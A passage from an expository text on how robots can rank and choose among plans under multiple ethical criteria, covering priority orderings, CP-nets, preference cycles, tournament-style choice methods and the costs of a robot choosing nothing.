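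To show transitivity, suppose x is preferred to y and y to z. Take any criterion c on which z is better than x. Either x and y or y and z must differ on c. From c and the criteria that outrank it, pick a criterion m on which at least one of these pairs differs, but above which neither does. Plan y can't be better than x on m, because a higher criterion would then have to favour x over y. Likewise, z can't be better than y on m. Since at least one pair differs on m, x must be better than z there. So m is not c and must outrank it, as the rule requires. The same argument, applied to all the criteria instead of just those from c upwards, gives at least one on which x is better than z.

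If one of any two criteria always outranks the other, the rule becomes the usual priority ordering. If the criteria outrank one another in a cycle, the proof fails. Gervois and colleagues give an example with four criteria, each outranking the next and the last outranking the first. One action is better on the first and third criteria, and the other is better on the second and fourth. Each criterion that favours one action is outranked by a criterion that favours the other, so each action is preferred to the other.

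A ranking without cycles can still have gaps. Suppose a robot ranks safety above both obedience and privacy but does not rank those two against each other. If two plans are equally safe, but one is more obedient and the other protects privacy better, the rule does not rank the two plans. Gervois and colleagues do not treat this as a fault, since permitting only one action may be too restrictive for a system that checks whether actions are ethical.

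### Conditional preference networks

Sometimes the importance of a criterion is fixed, but what counts as better on it depends on the situation. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents preferences of this kind. Each preference compares two values of a single attribute while everything else stays the same.

*Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, by Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, gives the example of someone who prefers a nearby holiday to a distant one, and prefers to drive to a nearby one but fly to a distant one. Comparing options that differ in only one attribute gives a full ranking, from most to least preferred: driving somewhere near, flying somewhere near, flying somewhere far, driving somewhere far.

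Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues use CP-nets in software agents that, like the robot's decision module, are built from beliefs and rules. Programmers usually express such an agent's preferences only through the order of its rules, which makes the reasons for that order hard to see. The researchers instead write the preferences down separately and convert them into a prioritised program before the agent runs, so it doesn't have to work them out while acting.

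A CP-net can contain a cycle if two attributes depend on each other. Consider a care robot that can stay in a patient's room or leave, with the door open or closed:

- With the door open, it prefers to stay, in case the patient wanders off.
- With the door closed, it prefers to leave, for the patient's privacy.
- If it stays, it prefers the door closed, so that nobody in the corridor can look in.
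- If it leaves, it prefers the door open, so that staff can hear the patient.

Staying with the door open is therefore better than leaving with it open, which is better than leaving with it closed, which is better than staying with it closed. But staying with the door closed is better than staying with it open, which completes the cycle.

Preferences can form a cycle only if the dependencies between attributes form a loop. Without such a loop, any cycle of preferences would have at least one attribute that changed while everything it depended on stayed the same. The ranking of that attribute's values would then be fixed, so each change would have to make it worse, and it could never return to its original value.

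### Choosing from a cycle

Suppose a person is walking towards danger. A robot can intercept them in three ways (plans x, y and z) or stand still (plan w). It ranks x above y, y above z, and z above x, and ranks all three above w. The best-plan rule selects nothing and does not even rule out standing still. Three methods from the study of voting and tournaments do better.

The *top cycle* is the smallest group of plans that are each preferred to every plan outside the group. Here it is x, y and z, because any smaller group leaves out a plan that is preferred to one of its members.

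The *uncovered set* contains every plan that no other plan covers. One plan covers a second if it is preferred to the second and to everything that the second is preferred to. Plan w is not preferred to any other plan, so x, y and z all cover it. Plan x is preferred to y but does not cover it, because y is preferred to z and x is not. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs in the cycle, so x, y and z are all uncovered.

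A *Kemeny ranking* orders the plans so as to reverse the fewest pairwise preferences. John Kemeny proposed the idea for combining voters' rankings, and the version for a single set of pairwise preferences is often called a Slater ranking. Any ranking must reverse at least one preference in the cycle. The orders x-y-z-w, y-z-x-w and z-x-y-w each reverse exactly one, so all three are Kemeny rankings.

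All three methods thus exclude standing still but leave the choice among x, y and z to a tie-break. They give different answers if one comparison changes so that w is preferred to x, perhaps because x would now risk knocking the person over:

| Method | w loses to all | w preferred to x | Properties kept | Cost for n plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | x, y, z | x, y, z, w | beta, gamma, Aizerman | about n² steps |
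| Uncovered set | x, y, z | x, y, z | gamma, Aizerman | at most about n³ steps |
| Kemeny ranking | x, y or z first | y first | none of the four | NP-hard |

With the changed preference, x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x. The top cycle therefore includes all four plans, because no smaller group beats everything outside it. The uncovered set still excludes w, because z beats w and also beats x, the only plan that w beats. The order y-z-w-x reverses only one preference, that for x over y, and every other order reverses more than one.

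No method can satisfy alpha here if it always chooses something and picks the preferred plan from every pair. Suppose it chooses x from x, y and z. If y is removed, it has to choose z over x. Path independence fails too, because the result depends on which plans the robot compares first, as it did with the single pass.

The example with the changed preference also shows how the methods differ on the other conditions. Plans x, y and w form a cycle, so every method accepts all three when they are the only plans available. Adding z removes w from the uncovered set but leaves x and y in it, which violates beta. In the Kemeny ranking, x can come first among x, y and w, and also among x, y and z, but not among all four plans, which violates gamma.

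The Kemeny ranking is the most decisive of the three, but it is hard to compute for large menus, with no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Five plans have only 120 possible orders, which a robot could check within its one-second cycle, but ten have 3,628,800.

None of these methods accounts for how much each preference matters. In the cycle that a tolerance created among plans A, B and C, all three methods would still allow A, although C is much safer for the person. A cutoff avoids that cycle, so a designer who can correct the comparison rule should do so before turning to these methods. The methods are more useful when the cycle comes from a vote or from people's considered judgements, which the designer may have no right to change.

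### When choosing nothing does harm

A robot can also refuse to choose, fall back on a default action or ask a person. The consequences of refusing depend on what happens in the meantime. In the self-preservation trial, the "human" stood still, so a robot that selected nothing would only have failed to reach its goal. In the rescue trials, the "human" was heading for danger, so a robot that stood still out of indecision would have broken Asimov's first law, which also covers harm through inaction.

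Delay can also remove options. In the earlier example of two interception points, the robot would reach P 10 seconds before the person and Q 15 seconds before. Each second without a plan shortens both leads by a second, so the robot could no longer reach P first after 10 seconds, or Q first after 15, although the half-metre rule would give it slightly longer. Waiting would not resolve a cycle caused by the comparison rule itself.

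One safeguard is to let the planner evaluate doing nothing as it would any other behaviour, which Grandi and colleagues' planning model allows by including a "skip" action. In the 2019 rescue trial, all five of the robot's plans involved walking somewhere. If it had also simulated standing still, its log would have recorded how close the "human" would come to danger, and a designer could see when refusing to choose a plan amounts to taking the worst option.

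A gap in the ranking is also not a good reason to refuse to choose. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. If two ways of intercepting a person would both keep that person safe, either is better than letting them walk on, even if nobody can say how the two compare.

A default action has to suit the situation. Stopping is often a sensible default for a machine whose own movement is the main hazard, but not for one meant to protect someone from another hazard. The designer could use the check that triggers the planner to set the default as well. The robot would then head for the earliest reachable interception point if the person needs protection, and stand still otherwise.

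Asking a person makes most sense for gaps and cycles, and little sense for ties, where the plans are equally good. A patient can say whether she would rather have a reminder or be left in peace, and someone shown all three preferences in a cycle may decide to give one up. The question also needs a deadline. A care robot planning tomorrow's visits can wait for hours, but a robot with 10 seconds to reach P has to set off while it waits for an answer.
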